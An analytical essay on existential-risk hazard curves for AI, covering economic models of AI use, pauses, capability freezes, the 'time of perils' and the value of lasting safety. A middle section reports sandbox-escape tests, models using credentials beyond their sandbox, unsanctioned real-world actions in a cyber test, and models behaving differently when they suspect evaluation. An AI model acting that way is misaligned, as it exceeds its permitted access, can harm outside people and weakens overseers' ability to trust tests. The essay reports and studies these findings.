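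With a constant hazard, the fortieth year of AI use is no more dangerous than the first, so the planner stops only because people have become rich enough that further use isn't worth the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) gives an example with two competing teams, in which the loser gets 30 percent less consumption than the winner and the leader starts with an advantage equal to 1.8 years of AI use. Overtaking the leader adds the same hazard however much AI the leader has already used, so the added danger never grows large enough to deter the rival. The leader has to keep going until both teams are so rich that winning is no longer worth the risk. That takes about 140 years of AI use, compared with the planner's 40, and cuts the chance of survival from 67 percent to about 25 percent.

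### Longer lives and safer alternatives

Jones's second model lets AI reduce ordinary deaths as well. It replaces the yearly hazard with a launch risk, the probability that a single deployment ends in catastrophe. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the planner accepts a launch risk of up to 4.9 percent. If the AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the limit rises to 29 percent. Without the lower death rate, even instant infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because welfare is bounded.

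Longer lives matter so much because they directly offset extinction risk. With a constant extinction hazard λ and a constant ordinary death rate m, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(λ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two hazards. An AI that added 0.4 percentage points of extinction hazard and removed 0.5 points of ordinary mortality would therefore make each person safer. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this trade because they think the death of everyone is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time.

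The launch-risk limit can become extreme when the planner cares a lot about the future. In one case, Jones lowers the discount rate until halving mortality makes the future count about eleven times as much. The planner then accepts a launch risk of up to about 91 percent, because a one-in-eleven chance of the more valuable future is worth as much as the certainty of the less valuable one. This assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. If AI does not lengthen lives, caring more about the future pushes the limit towards zero instead.

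Both models assume that the world without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject this assumption because existing technology may already carry state risk.

The first model also assumes that growth stops when AI use does. Houlden instead lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. With nearly logarithmic welfare, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15 in one case. With γ at 2 or 3 and the same growth and hazard, the planner never uses the AI, because ordinary growth already provides much of the benefit that would come from taking the extra risk.

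Houlden also considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard. He assumes that safety work during the pause lowers the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause can raise total welfare by as much as 3.27 percent, but only if curvature is low and the planner either discounts the future very little or gets the larger reduction in hazard. In the other cases, the planner loses more from delayed growth than they gain from the lower hazard.

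He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At 10 percent, a five-year pause cuts the hazard from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27 percent. In his original results, pausing was better only when the hazard fell quickly and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that an error had made his code miss better solutions, and that with the error corrected, pausing was better in more cases.

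### Delay, protection and dates

A pause that changes nothing except the starting date only postpones the AI hazard. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, forty years of AI use carry a 33 percent risk of catastrophe whether they start now or in ten years. The value of delay, meaning the cumulative hazard avoided by waiting another year, is therefore zero, and any background risk during the wait makes it negative. The pause still lowers the risk of a catastrophe before any fixed date. Forty years from now, a world that waited ten years would have had thirty years of exposure and a 26 percent chance of catastrophe.

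People may still value the time a pause gives them. If they intend to use the AI forever, a ten-year pause with no background risk raises expected survival time from 100 years to 110. This is Thorstad's result again, since ten years without hazard are worth exactly ten years. If the hazard comes from the state of the world rather than from running the AI, a pause adds no expected survival time.

Lasting protection is worth much more than temporary protection. If the hazard is 1 percent a year and monitoring halves it for ten years, expected survival time rises from 100 years to just under 105. A discovery that permanently removed 5 percent of the hazard would raise expected survival time to just over 105 years, and one that permanently removed half would raise it to 200.

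Under a constant hazard, a year of monitoring removes the same amount of hazard whenever it takes place, so there is no reason to save money for a critical period. Starting sooner is slightly better because a catastrophe could happen before the protection begins. At 1 percent a year, there is about a 10 percent chance that protection planned for ten years from now will come too late. Delaying lasting protection also means going without its benefits in the meantime.

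### Where the assumption fails for AI

Almost any smooth hazard curve looks flat over a short enough period, so a constant hazard may be a reasonable approximation for a few months in which the AI systems in use barely change. Over longer periods, developers build more capable systems, companies run more copies of them, and people give them more control. The hazard would then stay constant only if safety measures improved just fast enough to cancel out the added danger. Growiec and Prettner model the possibility that safety measures fall behind, with an extinction hazard that rises with consumption as the side effects of AI-driven growth build up.

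The hazard could also fall. In the discussion of Harris's summary, Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, asked what could keep existential risk at 10 percent a century for ever. Once a civilisation had invented nearly everything it could, it would face few surprises and could build defences against the dangers it knew about. The risk would stay constantly high only if some threat had no defence, or had one that was too expensive to build. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

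*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a modest chance that risk falls can undo Thorstad's conclusion. Uncertainty about r alone is not enough, because removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv at every constant level of risk. But if this century's risk is 20 percent, and surviving it brings a one-in-ten chance that risk falls permanently to 0.01 percent a century, then removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad accepts that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk would restore the case for astronomical value, but he finds the usual arguments for expecting one unconvincing, and he addresses the argument that AI itself could end the danger only in a footnote.

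## Rising hazard

When the hazard rises without end, each year that a world survives leads into a more dangerous one. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year today and doubles every two years. The formula for an exponentially rising hazard then gives a cumulative hazard over T years of

H(T) = 0.0144 × (2^(T/2) − 1)

where 0.0144 is today's hazard, 0.005, divided by the growth rate, ln 2 / 2. A hazard that stayed at 0.5 percent a year would take far longer to do the same damage.

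| Cumulative probability of catastrophe | Rising hazard | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 139 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 460 years |
| 99% | 17 years | 921 years |

Under the rising hazard, the risk reaches 10 percent after six years and 90 percent less than nine years later. Someone who accepts this curve and puts the risk by 2040 at 10 percent should therefore put the risk by 2049 at about 90 percent. The hazard rate passes 100 percent a year soon after year 15, which is possible because it is a rate, and 100 percent a year is equivalent to about 8 percent a month.

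Halving the hazard at every moment delays each of these dates by only about two years, the time the hazard takes to double. Under the constant hazard, the same halving would move the date of even odds from 139 years away to 277. Slowing the hazard's growth delays them longer. If the hazard doubled every four years instead of every two, even odds would come after 19 years instead of 11. The two-year doubling time is a guess, and during an AI takeoff it might be months.

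### A rise or the first half of a peak

Now suppose the hazard follows the same path until year 8, then halves every two years. In year 6, the hazard is 4 percent a year on both this peaked curve and the endlessly rising one, and the chance of a catastrophe by then was 10 percent on both. Accident records from those six years can't be used to determine which curve the world is on, because any given record is equally probable under both. But as seen from year 6, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 29 percent on the peaked curve and 100 percent on the rising one.

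The longer historical record also does little to rule out a steeply rising hazard. Herzog (2024) points out in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* that 250 years of industrial progress offer no evidence that technology is making extinction more likely. But a steeply rising hazard would also have produced a long period with no catastrophe. If the hazard in the example had doubled every two years throughout history, the cumulative hazard before today would be only 0.0144, or a 1.4 percent chance that the catastrophe would already have happened.

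The case for an endless rise therefore depends on what drives the hazard up, and on whether those causes will run out.

### Why the hazard might climb

One cause of rising hazard is that AI models are becoming more capable. Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system that gives them access only to certain files, programs and connections. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) warn that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things once outside.

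Another is growing use. In Herzog's economic model, AI intensity (roughly, how heavily the economy relies on AI) grows exponentially, and each increase adds more harm from risk than the last. An extended version lets a regulator pay for protection. The harm from risk, P, then changes according to

dP/dt = αL − βA − γP

where L is AI intensity, A is spending on protection, and the last term lets some of the harm fade by itself. Herzog shows that the regulator should buy either no protection or the maximum, and concludes that existential risks leave a choice between prohibiting the technology and leaving it alone. This all-or-nothing result owes a lot to the form of the equation. Each unit of A removes the same amount of harm, β, so if the first unit is worth buying, the last one is too. With diminishing returns to protection, the best policy could easily lie in between.

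The hazard may also rise because destructive technology becomes easier to use. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop people from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

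Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have to tell some of them why, which would spread the secret. Even if they all kept quiet, general progress in physics would soon enable any inventive science student to make the same discovery.

A few made-up numbers show how this raises the hazard. If 10,000 people can build such a weapon, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If ten million people can build it, and each person's chance of using it stays the same, the hazard is 100 percent a year, and the chance of at least one use within twelve months is 63 percent.

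Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, can be less severe than permanent loss of control. It includes any event that kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. It also results mainly from how people use a technology. But the same mechanism could apply to loss of control if cheaper computing let more groups run dangerous AI systems without safeguards.

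Some signs suggest that AI is lowering barriers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Anthropic exercise on biological threats in which teams worked with the new model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The reports were still far from workable plans, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

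Even if Bostrom is right, the hazard need not rise forever. He describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The danger from easily made nuclear weapons would last until someone invented an affordable defence, or permanently if no defence were possible. A single permanent vulnerability produces a high constant hazard. An endless rise requires new vulnerabilities to keep opening faster than old ones close. Bostrom doesn't claim that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way.

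### More systems, each better behaved

The hazard from deployed AI is the number of systems running, N, multiplied by the average hazard per system, r:

h = N × r

If N doubles while r halves, the hazard stays the same. The total hazard can therefore rise while individual systems become safer, or fall while use grows rapidly.

In Anthropic's 2026 models, the two factors are moving in opposite directions, at least for minor misbehaviour. The company releases its strongest model to the public as Fable and to approved organisations as Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

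Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced lower prices, output up to 30 percent faster than the previous version's, and wider access for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Pogorelec adds that in early tests Fable 5.2's safety filters blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. These changes suggest that use is growing, though none of them measures how many systems are running. If use doubled every six months, the growth would cancel a thirteenfold improvement in a little under two years.

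The hazard per system also has two parts: how often a system misbehaves, and how likely its misbehaviour is to end in catastrophe. The second part may grow as models become more capable. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results people can check. If a model misbehaves a thirteenth as often, but each incident is twenty times as likely to become irreversible, r rises.

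It is also unclear which systems to include in N. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, a few thousand copies with access to Anthropic's code and computers could matter more than millions of copies answering customers' questions.

### From sandbox tests to catastrophe

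A sandbox test measures how often a model breaks its limits when offered a particular incentive. Siren, the test O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe, gives the model a routine task and leaves something useful just outside the sandbox. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that newer Claude models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Both figures would change if the designers made the incentive stronger or weaker.

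Rates from outside such tests vary enormously. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, many from training and testing. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million. Neither rate gives a hazard of catastrophe, because nobody knows what fraction of such incidents would lead to permanent loss of control.

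Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). According to cheema, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the tests.

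Test awareness could explain the whole improvement in the sandbox results only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92 percent of the scenarios as tests, assuming it behaved perfectly when it recognised a test and as badly as Mythos 5 when it did not. The 43 percent figure doesn't rule this out, because it comes from different scenarios.

Progress on one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox tests, at 3.3 percent. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those tested when it ran as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products. Its hazard from misuse could be rising while its hazard from acting on its own falls. The *Risk Report* also lists the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale,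 in which case a run of good results would be weak evidence about the next model.

### A freeze in year six

In the earlier example, the hazard starts at 0.5 percent a year and doubles every two years. If the rise comes entirely from more capable models and the danger is a state risk, the hazard stays at its current level when developers stop making models more capable. The effect of a permanent freeze therefore depends heavily on when it starts.

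| Freeze begins | Hazard from then on | Chance of catastrophe before the freeze | Years from the freeze to even odds | Chance of catastrophe by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5% a year | 0% | 139 | 10% |
| Year 4 | 2% a year | 4% | 35 | 30% |
| Year 6 | 4% a year | 10% | 17 | 48% |
| Year 8 | 8% a year | 19% | 9 | 69% |

Without a freeze, catastrophe by year 20 is almost certain. A world that reaches year 6 without a catastrophe has an even chance of one within the next five and a half years if development continues. Freezing at year 6 roughly triples the time it can expect before a catastrophe. Each two-year delay in freezing halves that time, and even an immediate freeze leaves a constant hazard, so a catastrophe would still happen eventually.

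A freeze reduces the risk more if people use it to make existing systems safer. If safety work during a freeze starting in year 6 halved the hazard every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe from then on would be 44 percent. With the same work after an immediate freeze, it would be 7 percent.

The case for freezing weakens if the hazard is rising toward a peak and will later fall. With a peak in year 8, the cumulative hazard still ahead in year 6 is 0.35. A freeze at 4 percent a year accumulates that much hazard in less than nine years, so a longer freeze carries more risk than continuing past the peak. If the danger instead comes from training each new model, a freeze removes it completely, whichever curve is right.

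Stopping the most capable models from advancing does much less if the hazard is rising because AI is spreading. People can keep copying existing models, and cheaper hardware lets more people do so. Suppose capability and spread each account for half of the hazard's growth rate. After a freeze on capability in year 6, the hazard doubles every four years instead of every two. Even odds of catastrophe then arrive 8 years after the freeze, compared with 17 if capability accounted for all of the growth. If spread accounts for all of it, they arrive after five and a half years, the same as with no freeze.

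A freeze would then have to cover access and hardware as well as research. Bostrom similarly proposes that a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for customers, so that not everyone could own a synthesis machine. For AI, this would mean keeping dangerous models on a few companies' servers. That works only until someone steals or publishes a model, because copies are hard to recall.

### Whether societies respond in time

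A hazard that doubles forever may seem implausible because people react to danger. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before releasing them, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple safeguards made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96 percent less often. The spread of AI can also help defenders, which is the purpose of Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buys more safety as society gets richer, without waiting for an accident.

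These reactions make an endless rise less likely, but in the example the rise does nearly all of its damage within 15 years. To prevent that damage, societies have to respond quickly and keep responding. Even if a safeguard cut the whole hazard by 96 percent, a hazard that kept doubling every two years would return to its old level in a little over nine years. Just to hold the hazard steady, safety measures would have to cut the danger per unit of AI activity by 29 percent every year.

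Many responses also come only after something has gone wrong. That works for sandbox escapes, which people can investigate and repair, but it works for permanent loss of control only if smaller accidents give enough warning. In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, governments probably find the political will to act after bombs have destroyed a few cities. By then the knowledge has spread, and they resort to confiscating glass and placing whole communities under surveillance. He thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far stronger policing and global governance. Hanson warns that relying too heavily on governance is also dangerous.

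Stopping the rise still leaves the world unsafe. If safety measures improve just fast enough to hold the hazard at 4 percent a year from year 6 onward, the world still has a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within about 17 years, the same as under the freeze.

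## Peaked hazard and the idea of an acute period

Many of the people most worried about AI expect the hazard to climb for some years or decades and then, if the world is still intact, fall sharply. They don't expect it to rise forever or level off at a few percent a year. The dangerous stretch of such a curve is called an acute period.

To say that we are in an acute period is to claim that the hazard is high now, will stay high for only a limited time, and will be low afterwards. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. A hazard of 4 percent a year that never fell would satisfy only the first. The hazard could also drop without becoming low, if the world got past the danger from AI but still faced a 5 percent risk each century from engineered diseases. Or a second peak might follow a quiet century. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report from the think tank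 Rethink Priorities, lists a second peak among the ways the future could disappoint people who expect AI to end the danger.

### A time of perils

Writers usually trace the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined many planets on which a species discovers science, quickly gains the power to alter its world, and either sets limits soon enough or destroys itself. The lucky ones "safely pass through the time of perils". Sagan thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the related claim that we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time, though such a time need not be dangerous.

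In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. According to Bernard, about 10 percentage points of that came from AI, and about 3 each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. Ord hopes that humanity will outgrow its recklessness as a person does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, calls the period of danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, the "acute risk period". In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good future, people would need a stable period in which to work out what they want that future to be. They would choose badly under time pressure, so the acute period has to end first. MIRI thought that ending it would take some technology, and expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that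 could. It therefore thought the most likely route was a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that reliably does what its developers intend and has only the abilities needed for a few protective tasks. MIRI wanted the system to be minimal because each further ability would make alignment harder. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was the least surprising path to success, and that MIRI was not planning to build such a system itself.

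Seven years later, MIRI (2024) had lost most of its hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, while politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better. It thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to than any other it knew. Belief in an acute period therefore accompanied hopes for a careful AGI project at first, and later a call to stop all progress toward such AI.

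### How low the hazard must fall

MIRI's stable period could be fairly dangerous by Thorstad's standards. If people need fifty years to think and want a 95 percent chance of getting them, the hazard can be as high as 0.1 percent a year, or almost 10 percent a century. A future that lasts a thousand centuries on average requires a hazard of about 0.1 percent a century. An even chance of lasting a billion years requires an average of about one in 14 million a century.

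Over a long enough future, even a low floor adds more cumulative hazard than the peak. One century at 20 percent risk carries as much cumulative hazard as about 220 centuries at 0.1 percent per century. Whether a curve has an acute period therefore depends partly on how far ahead one looks.

If AI turned out safe but did nothing about other dangers, and these continued at the same rate in every later century, the world would still face a risk of about 7 percent a century on Ord's estimates. It could then expect only about 13 more centuries. Cutting that risk to 0.1 percent a century would mean removing nearly 99 percent of it.

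A contributor to the online discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that we could expect such a fall without knowing its cause, because the surprising part is the recent jump in risk. Humanity's long history suggests that the risk used to be low. If it is high now, a return to low levels seems no stranger than a permanent plateau. Someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century would hardly assume that the world was still as perilous as ours. Others replied that if large jumps are rare, the current level will probably persist, and that the hypothesis requires the risk to fall quickly to a very low level, not just to fall eventually. Because technology drives the risk, we can conclude little from the historical pattern alone, and the case for a fall depends on what could bring the hazard down.

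### AI that ends the danger

Bernard breaks the AI version of the argument into 18 premises, five of which concern keeping the hazard low after someone builds aligned AI. These five require that the AI can deal with the other existential risks, prevents anyone from later building a misaligned rival, and stays aligned indefinitely. They also require that malicious people never control it and that no unforeseen danger arrives that neither people nor AI can handle.

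The first premise could fail if biological attack is much easier than defence. An AI might then have to stop people from making biological weapons at all, and the necessary surveillance might be politically impossible. The premise could also fail if developers keep a system aligned by limiting its abilities, as MIRI proposed, because the system may then be too weak to defend the world.

Staying aligned indefinitely is also demanding, because an aligned AI has to protect people from its own later failures as well as from everyone else's. If the AI protector had just a 1 percent chance each century of a catastrophic drift away from human values, the hazard could never fall below 1 percent a century, ten times the level needed for a thousand-century future.

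There is a good argument that the danger from AI in particular comes only once. A contributor to the online discussion points out that if the first superhuman AI does not destroy us, a later hostile AI would face an opponent with similar abilities and a head start. Another contributor expects advanced technology to bring cheap detection of diseases, local production that can recover from disruption, and AI police able to enforce treaties for billions of years. A head start protects against a rival AI, but not against a dictator who controls the leading system.

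Bernard calculates that someone who is 75 percent sure of each of the 18 premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 0.56 percent sure that they all hold. He warns against taking this figure too seriously, since the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. Several also have no bearing on the hazard curve, such as whether animals in the future will have good lives. For the five premises about low hazard, the same 75 percent confidence gives 24 percent if they are independent and 75 percent if they are either all true or all false, and both figures are high enough to matter for policy.

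Thorstad leaves this mechanism out, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions about AI to answer in one paper. In the comments on Harris's summary, a reader called Larks objected that AGI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, titotal, defended Thorstad's focus on the arguments most common in academic work, but came to agree that AI deserved more than a footnote. Thorstad's criticisms of the other mechanisms therefore give someone who expects AI to end the danger little reason to reconsider.

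### Treaties, wisdom and other planets

An international agreement could lower the hazard without any help from AI. It would have to last, and it would have to cover everyone able to build a dangerous system, even as computers became cheaper. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing in each decade has a 40 percent chance of collapsing within a century, and the postponed danger would then return. Such an agreement works better as a way to gain time for something more permanent. MIRI suggests using the time to enhance human intelligence or learn to run human minds on computers, so that the resulting smarter people can work on alignment.

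Sagan and Ord hope for a deeper change, in which humanity becomes wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains how this would happen or how it would reduce risk by so much. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people started to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. Cutting the risk from 20 percent a century to 0.1 percent takes a two-hundredfold reduction. But Thorstad is comparing how much a country cares with how far the risk falls, and these need not be proportional. Countries that trusted each other enough to disarm might reduce the risk much more than twentyfold.

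Settling other planets protects best against disasters that strike one planet at a time. Suppose each of five settlements had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a century. The chance of losing all five that century would be only 0.03 percent. But if there were also a 1 percent chance that a single threat would destroy them all, the risk of losing every settlement would stay above 1 percent however many there were.

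The dangers that worry people most are this far-reaching. Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at one in ten thousand, so removing all of it would cut his estimate of total risk by less than a thousandth. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. Settling other stars might offer more protection, but he expects that to take millennia. One contributor to the online discussion thinks the number of settlements could double every century, reaching about a million after twenty centuries. Even if that ended the danger, a world facing a 20 percent risk per century would have only about a 1 percent chance of surviving that long. Settlement becomes more useful if AI is a one-off danger that people survive, because it can do more to reduce the risks that remain.

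### Wealth that buys safety

Pollution often rises as a country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air. Economists call this an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in a 2019 draft, which became a widely discussed working paper in 2020.

In his model, the hazard h rises with total consumption, C, and falls with total output of safety goods, F, which range from nuclear safeguards to protective laboratory equipment:

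h ∝ C^ε / F^β

If C and F both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). When β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even if people always spend the same share of their resources on safety. When ε is larger, a constant share makes the hazard rise forever, but the hazard can still turn down because the share can rise. As in Jones's model, people value survival more, relative to consumption, as they get richer, so they move workers and scientists into safety even if they care little about the distant future. If ε exceeds β by too much and research gets harder quickly enough, this shift won't prevent an eventual catastrophe.

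Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler model in which the technology level, A, sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety:

C = Ax and h ∝ A^α x^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and the share x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people keep consuming the old amount, x halves, which divides the hazard by four, so the net effect is to halve the hazard. While people are poor, the planner lets them consume everything and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts to give up consumption, and the hazard falls.

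How far the hazard falls depends on γ, the curvature of welfare in Jones's model. The planner weighs the welfare from a 1 percent rise in consumption, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), against the extra hazard multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off and the hazard has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). With γ at 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow for permanent survival. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

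The simulated hazard rises and falls slowly. It is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2 percent around 2049. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. Roughly nine tenths of the remaining hazard comes after the peak, and the hazard takes more than a thousand years to fall to 0.1 percent a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values to make the picture clear, so they are not forecasts. Still, a hazard curve can rise and fall without producing an acute period that ends within our grandchildren's lifetimes. If AI raised growth from 2 percent a year to 20 and the planner kept pace, the hazard would halve every 17 years.

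### Thorstad's objection and the reply

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he thinks Aschenbrenner's original model wrongly treats consumption as the cause of risk. People who fear rogue AI and engineered diseases blame technology. A society that consumed less would still know how to make a deadly virus. Moving people from making consumer goods to safety work may also do little without new technology, which can itself be dangerous. Stockpiling food would help people survive an asteroid impact, but preventing one requires a way to deflect asteroids, which someone could also use to send one toward Earth.

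Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to his criticism. In that model, every advance in technology directly raises the hazard, and people give up consumption only to become safer. The hazard can still rise and then fall, which answers the complaint about consumption. The model is a weaker answer to the complaint about dangerous safety technology, because they assume that further sacrifice always lowers the hazard. For AI, the sacrifice might include a ban on using systems that people already know how to build, which would keep the hazard low only as long as everybody obeyed.

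Thorstad also doubts that real governments would behave like the planner. A country with 5 percent of the world's people bears the full cost of its safety measures but gets about 5 percent of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy is far from optimal.

Another problem is that wealth buys safety only if whoever controls it wants to keep people safe, and an AI that controlled it might not. Growiec and Prettner consider an economy run by AI that does nothing to limit existential risk. In one version of their model, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs steadily while consumption grows exponentially. Quadrupling the growth rate then halves the expected time until extinction.

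### What a safe future does to the stakes

If the hazard does fall, surviving the present becomes far more valuable. Under constant hazard, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century. Suppose instead that this century's risk is r and every later century's is a lower figure, q. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, and a world that survives is now worth v/q instead of v/r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore

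r × v/q

With r at 20 percent and q at 0.1 percent, this is 0.2/0.001, or 200 centuries. Once the danger has passed, removing all of a century's risk is again worth only one century. In this case, the present would be both a time of perils and a hinge of history in Parfit's sense.

If the peril lasts N centuries, removing the first century's risk helps less, because the world still has to survive the other N − 1. Thorstad's general formula for this case is

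v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term never exceeds one century. When r is 20 percent, the second term shrinks by a fifth with each additional century of peril. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing all of this century's risk.

| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
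| 1% | 20 | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of a long life afterwards and should take great care to survive until Monday. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

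Protection that lasts through the whole perilous period avoids much of this shrinkage. With five perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, removing only the first century's risk is worth 83 centuries, while removing the risk from all five is worth about 674. Such protection is easier to provide when the period is short, which is one reason the period's length matters so much to people who work on AI. They typically expect it to last years or decades, which falls well within the first column of the table.

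Nobody knows the risk in later centuries, and averaging the possible values is misleading. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 20 percent a century. At the average of about 10 percent, removing this century's 20 percent risk would be worth only 2 centuries. But removing it is worth 2,000 centuries if the later risk is 0.01 percent and one century if it is 20 percent, so the expected value is about 1,000 centuries. One contributor to the online discussion makes this point using work by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods.

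Another contributor warns of the opposite mistake. Suppose the world is equally likely to be permanently dangerous, with a 20 percent risk each century, or permanently safe, with a 0.1 percent risk. Removing this century's risk adds one century to the expected future in either case, because the dangerous world's future is short and the safe world's risk is small. The mistake is to multiply the average risk this century, about 10 percent, by the average length of the future, about 500 centuries, and conclude that removing the risk adds 50 centuries. The stakes are that high only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

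### Getting through

People in an acute period should care about the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, which depends on the area under the hazard peak and not only on its height. Four years at a hazard of 10 percent a year give a 33 percent chance of catastrophe, while ten years at 5 percent give a 39 percent chance. The first path is safer despite having twice the yearly hazard, provided the hazard really does fall after four years. A policy that halves the hazard but doubles the length of the period leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

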